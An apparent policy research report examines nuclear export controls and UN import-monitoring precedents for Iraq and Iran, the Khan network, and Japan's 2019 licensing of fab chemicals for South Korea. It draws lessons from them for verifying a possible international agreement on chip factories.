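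In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former supervisor of Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. The government feared what he would reveal and disclosed much of it first, including documents on centrifuges and weapon design. According to a 1995 IAEA addendum, it also described a course of action, begun shortly after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, that could have become a crash programme.

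Another set of documents, from a farm, showed that Iraq's intelligence service had helped with secret purchases. An Iraqi official first denied this, then said these purchases were a very small part of the total (UN Security Council, 1997). He had an interest in playing them down, but if he was right, most of the purchasing went through more ordinary channels, where exporting governments had a better chance of noticing it.

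The sources disagree on some dates. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says Iraq admitted in October 1991 that Al Atheer was a site for weapon design, but Baute dates the admission to summer 1995. *L'AIEA en Iraq* (Dillon, 2002) reports that the Agency's main conclusion in 1997 was that it had found no indication that Iraq had succeeded in producing a weapon.

### 771 American licences

The American government had a record of many Iraqi purchases because it had licensed them. From 1985 to August 1990 the Commerce Department approved 771 export licences for Iraq, worth $1.5 billion, according to *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a 1991 analysis by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, later gave the same value. The New York Times reported that goods worth about $500 million were shipped. The licences covered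 computers, machine tools, radar parts and much else, so the nuclear share was probably small.

Most members of the suppliers' group had no dual-use list at the time, but the United States did. A 1978 law required a list of items that could be significant for nuclear explosives, and the Commerce Department was supposed to consult the Energy Department before licensing them. The Wisconsin Project found that only 24 of the 771 licences went to the committee of government agencies that reviewed nuclear exports. The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission bought ten items from the nuclear list, and the committee reviewed three of them. It reviewed a computer worth $24,390 but not one worth $2.8 million.

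An honest end-use statement achieves little if the official who reads it does not want to refuse the license. In early 1988 the department licensed the sale of machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million to a buyer that was fairly frank about their uses, which included work on rocket cases. The buyer also purchased for a site that Western intelligence documents linked to centrifuges. Since 1984, German intelligence had suspected the exporter, a German company, of selling Pakistan equipment for making nuclear weapon fuel. The department approved both applications within two months.

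The Wisconsin Project also reports that the department declined to attend a meeting on Iraq that the CIA called in early 1989, on the ground that its "judgment might be contaminated". The group argues that the department's own criteria would have justified refusing many of the licences. That seems right, but licensing officers were also following national policy. GAO notes that few foreign policy controls applied to dual-use sales to Iraq until August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

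The volume of licences would have made the pattern hard to see in any case. The United States issued about 336,000 licences for nuclear-related dual-use goods between 1985 and 1992, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994). The 771 Iraqi licences would be about one in 440 of these, although the two counts only partly overlap in period and category. Officials would have needed a reason to pull out the Iraqi files and read them together.

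The same audit found that the government used inadequate criteria to select its checks on buyers, carried out those checks ineffectively and did not verify other governments' assurances. The United States had sometimes accepted such assurances instead of refusing a license. GAO's *Controlling Exports of Dual-Use Nuclear-Related Equipment* (1983) explains that when other countries also sold an item, the United States would consider licensing it in return for a written promise. The promise communicated American concerns and gave officials a basis for raising the matter later.

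Other parties also saw parts of Iraq's purchasing. Iraq used about 80 branches of foreign banks and dozens of shipping companies for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, according to a UN Security Council document (2005). Only some suppliers knew what the goods were for. Iraq's nuclear purchasing may have been similar, with each firm seeing one order and nobody comparing the orders.

### The rules after Iraq

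Exporters were already discussing wider controls before the war. In 1990, a committee at the treaty's review conference recommended that states coordinate their controls on goods such as tritium, which matter for weapons but are not mentioned in the treaty. In its history, which the IAEA reissued in May 2026, the suppliers' group gives this recommendation and the evidence from Iraq as its two reasons for creating the Dual-Use List.

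The group's 1992 requirement for safeguards on all nuclear material would have made no difference in Iraq, which had already accepted them. The Dual-Use List, adopted the same year, would have obliged other exporting governments to examine sales they had been letting through. But American officials already had a list and approved the sales anyway, so that year's agreements to share information about refused exports and suspicious purchases may have been just as important.

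The Additional Protocol followed in 1997 and provided for export reports and wider access for inspectors. Baute believes that with such powers the Agency would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for buildings on a site that inspectors already visited, but Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere if it had expected them to search those buildings.

### The Khan network

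Khan worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European centrifuge company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and led the country's enrichment programme, which bought heavily from European firms. According to the Wisconsin Project, the German company that sold Iraq machine tools and lasers had been suspected of supplying Pakistan's programme too, and press reports in 1987 said it had tried to smuggle enrichment blueprints to Pakistan through Switzerland.

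From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Most public knowledge of the network comes from confessions and government statements, so the broad outline is more certain than the details.

In October 2003, acting on American and British intelligence, authorities diverted a German-owned ship bound for Libya and removed crates of centrifuge parts. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts, which had travelled through Dubai. The factory's owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. That March, Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons programmes. In December it announced that it would give up the programmes, and it then let inspectors into undeclared sites. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

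This time the Trigger List already covered centrifuge parts, but neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the suppliers' group, so its guidelines did not bind them.

The group adopted its catch-all rule at a meeting in Göteborg in 2004. According to the history that the IAEA reissued, the purpose was to strengthen participants' national controls. The rule might have helped a member government stop unlisted tools or materials bound for a factory like the one in Malaysia, but it could not have stopped the factory from shipping finished parts.

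UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, addressed the problem more directly because it requires every state to set up and enforce export controls, including controls on end users. The United States had proposed such a resolution in September 2003, before the seizure, so the Khan affair probably helped it pass but did not prompt it. In 2005 the suppliers' group agreed on a procedure for suspending nuclear sales to countries that break their safeguards agreements.

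Under a chip agreement, a workshop outside the exporters' group might make spare parts for lithography or etching tools in the same way. An exporters' list would miss these parts unless the workshop's own government controlled and reported their sale.

### What exposed the hidden sites

The table summarises how five secret programmes came to light. The Libyan entry draws on the events of 2003, and the others follow Baker.

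| State | What came to light | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment and weapon design | Defeat in war and the inspections that followed |
| North Korea | More plutonium than declared, and hidden sites | The Agency's first inspections, then American tips |
| Iran | Undeclared nuclear facilities | Intelligence tips, and one late admission by Iran |
| Libya | Undeclared nuclear facilities | Secret talks, the seized cargo and Libya's own admission |
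| Syria | A probable reactor | Western intelligence, after Israel had bombed it |

In Syria, North Korea and Iran, intelligence agencies supplied most or all of the information that led the Agency to the hidden sites. Baker found no case in which the Agency located such a site mainly through its routine procedures.

Control lists do not appear in the table, but they may have contributed indirectly. Intelligence agencies watch nuclear trade, and an exporter's query or a refused licence may have prompted some of their tips. Agencies rarely explain how they got their information, so outsiders cannot measure this contribution.

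Shipping records helped the Agency test Syria's explanation for one purchase. The government said it had bought the material to shield hospital rooms for radiation therapy, but the shipping documents gave the use as acid filtration. The contradiction showed that Syria's explanation was unreliable, though it did not prove that the material was for a reactor.

Procurement records can also support a false suspicion. Inspectors were absent from Iraq between late 1998 and late 2002, and Baute writes that outsiders accepted worst-case conclusions drawn from Iraqi attempts to buy goods. After inspectors returned, they had found no evidence by March 2003 that the nuclear programme had revived. He says that detailed information on Iraq's import contracts and known attempts at secret buying, even taken together, had been far from enough to judge what was happening in the country.

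Informants can also mislead investigators. In 1995 the IAEA received papers from an anonymous sender, who claimed they were official Iraqi records proving that the weapons programme had restarted. The IAEA reported that its staff compared the papers with the seized documents, interviewed people and collected environmental samples before concluding that the papers were not authentic. Staff could recognise the errors in wording and layout only because they already held so many genuine documents.

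### Baker's record and the two cases

Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. Early safeguards repeatedly missed their secret work, but by his account every programme that escaped notice at first was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. He also found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards.

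The claim holds for Iraq, but mostly not because of the safeguards. Baker himself says that the programme was discovered only because the coalition won the war Iraq had started by invading Kuwait. Without the invasion, Iraq might have had several more years to work on it. Iraq also planned to recover highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, and inspectors learned the details of this plan in 1995, more than four years after the war.

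Libya and Iran, two of Khan's customers, fit Baker's claim. North Korea shows its limits, because discovery did not end the programme. The country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and later built weapons, although the first ones probably used plutonium it had made itself. Pakistan is not counted because it never joined the treaty, yet it built nuclear weapons with the help of foreign purchasing that Khan later turned into an export business. Baker's record therefore covers only states that joined, and it shows no failures partly because North Korea left.

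Seven cases are also too few to show that the risk is small. If each programme had independently had a one-in-three chance of producing a weapon before anyone found it, all seven would still have failed about 6% of the time. The record is, however, good evidence that secret programmes do not usually succeed.

Baker reports no known major failure of the stronger system, in which states also accept the Additional Protocol, but he calls it nearly untested against secret weapons work. Its one known test is Iran, where the Agency detected undeclared activities but could not establish the details. For 2021, the Agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

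### Delay and cost

A control list can slow a programme even if it never helps anyone detect one. A buyer who is refused an item has to find another seller, make it, accept a poorer substitute or change the technical plan. These all take time and skilled staff, and another purchase may attract attention.

According to the IAEA, Iraqi scientists and senior officials told inspectors in 1994 that export controls and some suppliers' voluntary refusals had severely hampered Iraq's laser enrichment project by denying it critical equipment, including one type of laser. The inspectors saw no sign that the project had ever separated any uranium.

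These accounts came from people explaining a failure, whose government had denied three years earlier that the project existed. The inspectors also thought the project was poorly focused and short of expertise, so it might have failed even with the right lasers. In 1987 Iraq reduced it to monitoring the field and moved key staff to other work, notably electromagnetic separation. The controls may therefore have shifted effort from one method to another, which would mean they delayed the whole programme less than they delayed the laser work.

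The Trigger List probably hindered Iraq more broadly, since the country had to build listed equipment from ordinary industrial goods. It is hard to say how much time this took, and Baute stresses how much Iraq achieved in the four years from 1987 to 1990.

Delaying a hidden fab might be more useful than delaying a bomb programme, because a fab that masters a chip generation five years late produces chips that its rivals have already surpassed, while a nuclear weapon is just as destructive if it is finished late. This difference would shrink if the agreement had also stopped everyone else from making better chips, because the late fab would have less to catch up with.

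## Import channels run by the United Nations for Iraq and Iran

To track what Iraq bought after the Gulf War, the United Nations ran a system from 1996 in which Iraq and the exporting country each had to report the sale of a listed item before the goods were shipped. From 2016 to 2025 it ran another for Iran, in which the exporting government had to get approval before the sale. These systems are the closest precedents for making a distrusted country declare every listed chip input it imports, because officials learned who the buyer was and had a right to check the goods after delivery.

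### Two notices for each sale

In October 1991 the Security Council asked for a system to monitor Iraq's imports, and it approved the system on 27 March 1996 in Resolution 1051. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). The International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear items. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had been finding and destroying Iraq's other banned weapons since 1991, handled chemical, biological and missile items. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that before 1996 governments could decide for themselves which goods were suitable for export to Iraq.

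Under the rules in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995), a sale began with a notice from Iraq. A joint unit of the two bodies in New York gave the transaction a number, which Iraq passed on to the supplier. Before shipment, the supplier's government sent the unit a second notice listing the supplier, the buyer, the item and the expected shipping date. The shared number let staff match the two notices even if Iraq and the supplier described the goods differently. Such differences are one source of error in the OPCW's yearly totals.

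Iraq had to report everything on the lists, including items described only in general terms, while exporting governments had to report only items that the lists identified specifically. An Iraqi notice with no matching supplier's notice could therefore be legitimate, but a supplier's notice with no Iraqi match meant that Iraq had failed to report a purchase. Staff could thus see at once which mismatches to pursue.

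If inspectors found an item that Iraq should have reported but had not, the rules created a strong presumption that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose, and inspectors could have it destroyed or removed. They therefore did not have to prove what the item was for, which is usually the hardest part. A chip agreement could treat an unreported lithography tool the same way, as long as the list was clear enough for an honest buyer to know what to report.

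Staff also monitored how much Iraq imported. If it imported more of a dual-use item than its permitted industries needed, UNSCOM or the Agency would first call on it to stop, and the joint unit would then recommend that other states sign no new contracts for the item. Under a chip agreement, inspectors could compare a country's photoresist purchases with what its declared fabs can use, and ask suppliers to pause sales if the country kept buying too much.

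The drafters expected some goods to travel through third countries. Customs offices usually don't treat goods in transit as imports, so the transit country may have no record of the buyer. It had to tell the joint unit only if it learned that the goods were now bound for Iraq.

The notices did not stop any sales by themselves. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996) describes the system as a source of timely information, not an international licensing regime. While sanctions lasted, a committee of Council members, called the 661 Committee after the resolution that created it, still decided on each request. Iraq stayed under sanctions until after the 2003 invasion, so the notice system never operated under normal trade.

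### Sixty notices in six months

The system was fully running by October 1996, about seven months after the vote. Inspectors could tag each reported machine when it arrived, visit any border post without warning and make Iraq hold a consignment unopened until they had inspected it. Iraq had to keep the contract, shipping papers and letters of credit for every notified import and send copies with the goods to their destination. *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, apparently an Iraqi account, describes inspectors spending days at each entry point and visiting private traders, small plants and food companies.

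UNSCOM (1994) did not expect import notices to be enough on their own, and its plan combined them with regular site visits, aerial surveillance, remote sensors and an inventory of all dual-use equipment in Iraq. The table shows the four teams working there by October 1998, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*.

| Team | Inspectors | Sites | What it tracked |
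|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 6 | 63 | 159 tagged pieces of equipment and over 2,000 tagged missiles |
| Chemical | 10, plus 4 specialists | 120 | 518 tagged pieces of equipment and thousands of tonnes of chemicals |
| Biological | 11 | 91 | 1,335 tagged pieces of equipment |
| Export/import | 5 | Wherever goods arrived | About 60 notified transactions in six months |

Sixty notices in six months is about one every three days, up from about 50 in the previous six months. Most of those 50 were for goods that Iraq bought under the oil-for-food programme, which let it sell oil under United Nations supervision and spend the money on civilian needs. UNSCOM (1998) concluded that even at this pace it would need significantly more resources to apply its procedures in full, and warned that the problem would become serious once sanctions eased.

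A fab would strain such a system much more. If it bought 50 listed materials and restocked each one monthly, it would generate 600 notices a year, more than five times as many as all of Iraq did in the year to October 1998. Buying machines would add few more.

Some of the difficulty came from the lists. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported a United Nations panel's view that the lists were already more comprehensive than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group, because of the particular ways Iraq had made its weapons. They included crop sprayers, which farmers owned all over the country, and sulphur, of which Iraq held more than two million tonnes. Supplier governments generally cooperated but were often unsure what to report. By October 1998 UNSCOM was reconsidering its definitions and expected that it could safely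 raise some thresholds.

Inspectors also kept finding dual-use equipment that Iraq had not declared, including several hundred pieces in the six months to April 1997, according to UNSCOM (1997). Iraq may have owned many of these before the system began, so they are poor evidence of hidden imports, but they left large gaps in the inspectors' inventory.

UNSCOM traced many of the errors to the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors. Factories had often given the directorate accurate information, which it altered before passing on. A chip agreement could make this harder by having each fab send its figures to the inspectors directly as well as through its government.

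### After the inspectors left

In late October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer admit American inspectors, and from 3 November it blocked all inspections. Monitoring resumed on 22 November. In the meantime Iraqi staff had moved significant pieces of dual-use equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras, and somebody had tampered with the cameras. When UNSCOM asked what had happened to the equipment, Iraq replied that it was not necessary to provide this information. Inspectors found no direct evidence that anyone had misused it, but they had to rely on later visits to work out what had gone on.

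The longer break began on 16 December 1998, when the inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes. They did not return until late 2002. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, and asked it and the Agency to set up a unit to run the import system (United Nations 1999). Exporting governments kept sending notices of dual-use sales to New York, according to UNMOVIC, whose staff also updated the lists in 2001. Staff therefore still knew what honest exporters had reported, but nobody could tag a machine on arrival or check that it had stayed where the notice said it would be.

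Between 1999 and 2002, Iraq bought heavily for its missile programme. UNMOVIC (2004) found that a network of government and private trading companies had bought guidance parts, test equipment and production machinery through chains of foreign intermediaries. Some of these goods went into the Al Samoud-2, which UNMOVIC judged in February 2003 to be a banned missile.

Iraq also imported engines from a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. It declared 380 to UNMOVIC, but the American-led search team later estimated the number at more than 680. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives much lower figures, with 131 engines declared and 231 found. In both accounts, the later figure is at least three quarters higher than the declared one.

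The chemical and biological purchases of those years were less alarming. Iraq reported most of them in October 2002, when it handed over four years of overdue declarations, and UNMOVIC found no evidence that it had used or planned to use the goods for weapons. They included chemical process equipment that Iraq had bought without notice and then used for permitted purposes. Inspectors who applied the strong presumption to that equipment would have been wrong about why Iraq bought it. The rule was still useful because it penalised failure to notify, but a breach was weaker evidence of a weapons programme than the drafters assumed.

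UNMOVIC pieced together the purchasing network from inspections, interviews, computer files and Iraq's own declarations. Notices from exporting governments could have added little, since dealers who smuggle missile engines are unlikely to report them.

UNMOVIC (2006) later wrote that import and export monitoring had provided "a high degree of confidence" that nobody had diverted the dual-use goods it covered. UNMOVIC was judging its own work, but searches after the invasion supported its conclusion by finding no weapons stocks or revived programmes. Sanctions and ordinary inspections were operating at the same time, so nobody can say how much the notices added.

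The security of tagged equipment also depended on the site that held it. In October 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, the IAEA (2004) reported that high-quality dual-use equipment it had once monitored had disappeared. It had traced some industrial items from monitored sites to other countries, but none of this equipment. Serial numbers alone would not let officials track a fab's tools through a war or a change of government.

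### Contracts on hold

Ordinary trade with Iraq was subject to long delays, mostly because of the 661 Committee. Oil-for-food exports began in December 1996, and in February 1998 the Council raised the limit on oil sales from $2 billion to about $5.3 billion every six months (Congressional Research Service, 2004). More oil money meant more contracts to review. Any Committee member could put a contract on hold, and members often did so when they thought the goods might have a military use.

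Figures from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which ran oil-for-food, show how holds affected spare parts for the oil industry. By 4 December 1998 the Office had received 397 contracts for these parts. The Committee had approved 198 and put 119 on hold, or 30% of the total by number and 19% by value. In the latest week reported, the Committee had approved 23 contracts and held 19 more. Delaying these parts could also slow the oil production that paid for food and medicine.

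The Council tried to limit the reviews to goods of concern. After the December 1999 resolution, the United Nations arranged for any goods on the Resolution 1051 list to be marked in the customs report the Committee received with each application. In May 2002, when billions of dollars' worth of contracts were on hold, the Council went further and adopted the Goods Review List in Resolution 1409. The list ran to several hundred pages and included some trucks and telecommunications equipment.

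United Nations experts now checked each application against the Goods Review List. If they found no listed items, the sale went ahead without the Committee. If they found any, the Committee reviewed those items and could still approve them. Previously, a single member's doubts could stop a contract for almost anything, but now the doubts had to concern a listed item. The list was in force for only about ten months before the invasion, too short a time to show how much delay it removed.

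A list of this kind speeds up trade by letting through everything that is not on it. That helps a country that mostly imports food and pumps, but it would help a fab much less, because many of its regular purchases would be on the list. Officials could avoid reviewing every delivery by approving a declared fab's expected needs once a year and counting shipments against the total.

### Iran's Procurement Channel

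In July 2015 Iran agreed with six governments and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and created a Procurement Channel for nuclear-related purchases. The channel opened in January 2016. The UN Security Council (2016) reports that it set up a network of representatives from its member states and a line of communication with the Joint Commission, the body in which Iran and the other parties oversaw the deal.

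The channel covered everything on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two existing lists, plus any other goods that the exporting state thought could help Iran with enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water work outside the deal. A few supplies were exempt, such as equipment for light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor.

Before a company could sell Iran a listed machine, its government had to apply to the Council. The application described the goods, named the exporter and the Iranian buyer, stated how and where the machine would be used, and included an end-use certificate signed by an Iranian authority. A working group of the Joint Commission then had 20 working days to respond, or 30 if a member asked for more time. One objection was enough to prevent a recommendation at this stage. If nobody objected in time, the group recommended approval, and the sale could go ahead unless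 the Council voted within five working days to reject it.

A proposal that met no objections therefore took seven weeks at most. Exporters also needed a national licence, but seven weeks is still shorter than the four months that the British government tells exporters of Trigger List items to allow. A hold in the 661 Committee had no time limit, whereas under the Iranian rules a proposal moved forward if a deadline passed without an objection.

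Before shipping, the exporting government had to obtain the right to verify how and where the buyer used the goods, and be able to exercise it. For Trigger List items, Iran also had to let the Agency visit the place of use. The exporting government had to report the delivery to the Council within ten days. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines do not require this verification, so the channel was stricter than the system from which it took its lists.

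Governments sent the channel only a few dozen proposals. The Joint Commission approved most of them and refused a handful, and applicants withdrew some others. The number may have been small because Iran needed few listed goods from abroad, because foreign firms were afraid to sell to it, or because buyers went elsewhere. Some governments told the United Nations about suspected transfers of dual-use materials that should have gone through the channel but had not. If a declared fab stopped applying, the reason would be easier to work out, because the fab would either have closed or found another supplier.

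Fear of American sanctions probably explains much of the low volume in later years. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. Later that year the UN Secretary-General still called the channel "a vital transparency and confidence-building mechanism". It remained the only lawful route for these sales, but approval from the Joint Commission was of little use to a company that risked losing its American customers.

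The channel formally stayed open for seven more years. The Joint Commission's nineteenth report covered the period up to 26 May 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). The President had to forward the report because no Council member was serving as Facilitator, the role responsible for overseeing the resolution.

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was not keeping its commitments. Under Resolution 2231, this started a 30-day countdown, after which the older United Nations sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The Council did not, and in late September the three governments declared the sanctions restored. Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid and argued that the resolution expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025, ten years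 after the deal came into effect.

The channel has no legal basis on either view, because the resolution ended the approval procedure. The dispute is about what replaced it. If the sanctions returned, they ban most of the sales that used to go through the channel for approval. If the resolution expired, only national export controls and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines apply.

### Who could switch the channels off

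The Security Council imposed Iraq's import channel under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which makes decisions binding on all states, but Iraq could still disable the inspections within days by refusing entry. Iran negotiated its channel and helped to run it, but its cooperation seems to have mattered less than disputes among the other parties. The United States left the deal while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.

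The exporters' notices lasted longest in Iraq, continuing for years without inspectors because each exporting government collected them at home. Iran's applications stopped once the resolution behind them no longer applied. Chip exporters could guard against a similar collapse by writing the reporting duty into their own licensing laws. Because only a few countries make lithography tools and advanced photoresists, they could keep comparing their sales to a country after it expelled inspectors.

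## Chip factory inputs already on chemical and nuclear lists

Several goods that chip factories buy already need export licences because they can also be used to make nerve agents or enrich uranium. Chipmakers and their suppliers have therefore been filling in end-use paperwork for years. Two cases illustrate the uses and limits of this paperwork. In 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of hydrogen fluoride and two other materials for South Korean factories, and in 2012 American prosecutors charged a salesman with sending pressure gauges to Chinese buyers who were not named on any licence.

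### Which inputs need a licence now

The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) names 91 chemicals that can serve as chemical weapons precursors. The group notes that 25 of them, including hydrogen fluoride, are in none of the Convention's Schedules. The table combines this list with the Schedules and the Dual-Use List. The nuclear entries follow the 2019 text that the IAEA published, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) kept the same limits for gauges and pumps.

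| Input | Use in a fab | List | Threshold | Reason for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning | Australia Group | None | Sarin precursor |
| Ammonium bifluoride | Some etching solutions | Australia Group | None | Nerve agent precursor |
| Phosphorus oxychloride | Adding phosphorus to silicon to change how it conducts | Australia Group; Schedule 3 | None for a licence; 30 tonnes a year for a production declaration | Nerve agent precursor |
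| Arsenic trichloride | Source of arsenic for some specialised chips | Australia Group; Schedule 2, part B | None for a licence; one tonne a year for a site declaration | Precursor of lewisite, a blister agent |
| Chlorine trifluoride | Cleaning deposition chambers | Dual-Use List | None | Uranium processing |
| Pressure gauges | Measuring gas in etching and deposition tools | Dual-Use List | Corrosion-resistant sensing parts, and an error below 1% of full scale for gauges that read up to 13 kilopascals | Gas centrifuges |
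| Large vacuum pumps | Emptying tool chambers of air | Dual-Use List | Inlet of 380 mm or more, moving 15 cubic metres a second, with a very low final pressure | Uranium enrichment |

The Australia Group sets no minimum purity or quantity for its chemicals, so its list covers hydrogen fluoride for a glassworks as well as for a fab. The group also controls every chemical with the same structural formula, whatever name it is sold under. In 1995 the American licensing office revised its own list to make clear that it covered hydrofluoric acid, which is hydrogen fluoride dissolved in water (Bureau of Export Administration, 1995).

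The Convention's declaration rules would rarely apply to a fab. Site declarations for Schedule 3 chemicals cover only production, so a fab would not have to declare its use of phosphorus oxychloride. It would have to declare arsenic trichloride only if it used more than a tonne in a year, which is probably far more than most fabs need. Export licences for these chemicals record sales to chipmakers that the Convention's site declarations miss.

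The technical limits for gauges do little to distinguish a fab from an enrichment plant. The gas in a centrifuge and many of the gases in an etching tool are corrosive, so both need gauges that resist corrosion and measure low pressures accurately. The pump entry probably covers fewer chipmakers, because most pumps on chipmaking tools are too small to meet its limits.

The UK government (2025) puts the entries from each group's list into its own control lists, so exporters do not have to consult each group's list separately. A code letter shows which international arrangement each entry came from. Governments could add the items in a chip agreement under a new letter.

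### Japan's 2019 licences for South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced two changes to its controls on exports to South Korea. From 4 July, exporters needed individual licences for listed types of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic that display makers use. The second change took effect on 28 August, when Japan removed South Korea from its "white list" of countries exempt from its catch-all controls.

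Until July, a company could sell the three materials under a bulk licence, which lasts up to three years and relies on the exporter to check its customers. An individual licence covers one contract, which may include several shipments. It adds a check by staff at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), according to *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019) by CISTEC, a Japanese non-governmental centre that specialises in export controls. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that METI moved individual licence applications for these materials from its regional offices to its Security Export Licensing Division.

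Of the three materials, hydrogen fluoride was controlled under the Australia Group's list and the other two under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which exporting governments coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Only advanced types of those two, such as photoresists for EUV lithography, needed a licence. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) puts the licensed share at less than 1%. Resists for chips then in mass production needed no licence.

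An applicant had to submit the contract and an end-use certificate. In the certificate, the buyer promised not to use the goods for military purposes and to obtain consent before passing them on. Officials then checked several points:

- whether the end user named in the contract would use the goods itself;
- whether it managed its stocks carefully;
- whether it might send the goods to a third country;
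- whether anything about the business or the delivery route looked suspicious.

CISTEC also advised Korean buyers to explain what the material did in their manufacturing process and why they needed the stock they held. These answers would be especially useful for finding a hidden fab, because they indicate how much a declared factory should be buying. The standard promise about military use would be much less useful, since an undeclared fab could breach a chip agreement even if it made chips only for civilian customers.

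METI said it made the change because "inappropriate incidents" had occurred, Korean officials had not held the talks Japan had asked for, and customers often ordered these materials at short notice. It refused to describe the incidents because they concerned individual companies. Itsunori Onodera, a senior politician in Japan's ruling party, was more specific. According to CISTEC's summary, he said that Korean companies had requested 100 units of hydrogen fluoride and seemed to have used 70 in production, and that the Korean government had not replied to questions about the other 30.

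The Korean government believed Japan was retaliating for a court ruling, according to *Korea brings complaint over Japan's export controls to General Council* (Raja, 2019). In late 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese company to compensate Koreans who had been forced to work for it. Japan could have had real concerns about the exports and still have timed its controls for political reasons.

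### The public evidence of diversion

CISTEC, which defended Japan's decision, collected the incidents that might explain it. None of them shows Japanese hydrogen fluoride reaching a weapons programme.

The best-documented incident concerned Korean chipmakers' factories in China. Japan exported about 36,800 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in 2018, and South Korea recorded exports of 4,050 tonnes to China. These went to two provinces where Korean companies had factories, and the Korean authorities had licensed the sales. CISTEC argues that the Japanese licences covered use only by the named company in South Korea, so shipments to its Chinese plant also needed Japanese permission.

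If that is right, some companies broke the terms of their licences, but the material still went to make chips. The incident matters for a chip agreement because the same buyer used the material at a different factory. An end-use statement naming only the company would not show which of its fabs used the material, and one of those fabs might be undeclared.

China recorded about 4,000 tonnes of imports from these shipments, roughly 1% less than the exports South Korea recorded. Even this 50-tonne gap would count as a transfer discrepancy if hydrogen fluoride were a Schedule 3 chemical.

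Another mismatch was proportionally much larger. South Korea recorded sending 39,650 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride to Japan, while Japan recorded receiving only 120 kilograms. Korean opposition politicians asked where the other 99.7% had gone. The government first said it did not know, and later explained that companies had returned defective material to Japanese suppliers.

The missing amount equals about 0.1% of what Japan shipped to South Korea in 2018. Differences in how customs offices classified the returned goods might explain much of the gap, but CISTEC reports no check that settled the matter. It points out that South Korea required no licence for returns, so a company could have used a false return to hide an export. A chip agreement would need to track returned goods, because fabs send defective materials and worn parts back to suppliers.

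Critics of South Korea also cited 156 illegal exports that Korean authorities had detected since 2015. Seventy involved goods on the Australia Group's lists, and 29 involved goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, including some semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Two of the cases were shipments of hydrogen fluoride or its acid, one to Vietnam and one to the United Arab Emirates. CISTEC does not say that Japanese companies supplied the material in either case.

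CISTEC saw the total as a sign of weak controls, partly because three companies accounted for 43% of the cases. But a country that investigates more will find more illegal exports, so the total alone cannot show whether South Korea's controls were weaker than its neighbours'.

### Delays, new suppliers and the 2023 settlement

METI approved its first individual licence under the new rules on 8 August 2019, five weeks after they took effect, according to the announcements listed by METI. Jin (2019), in *Japan allows first exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea*, reported on 29 August that Japan had approved a first shipment of that material and two of photoresists. CISTEC gives the position at the start of November:

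| Material | Licences reported | Time to review |
|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresists | 3 | About 30 to 40 days |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Granted in late September | About 15 days |
| Hydrogen fluoride gas | 2 | About 50 to 90 days |
| Liquid hydrogen fluoride | Still under review | |

The delays seem to have done little immediate damage. In October 2019 South Korea's industry ministry said it had received no reports of harm to production. But at the World Trade Organization (WTO) the following July, South Korea argued that the licences had caused unnecessary delays, uncertainty and cost, according to Asia Economy's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. Both statements could be true, because a factory can keep running by drawing on its stocks or paying more for another supplier.

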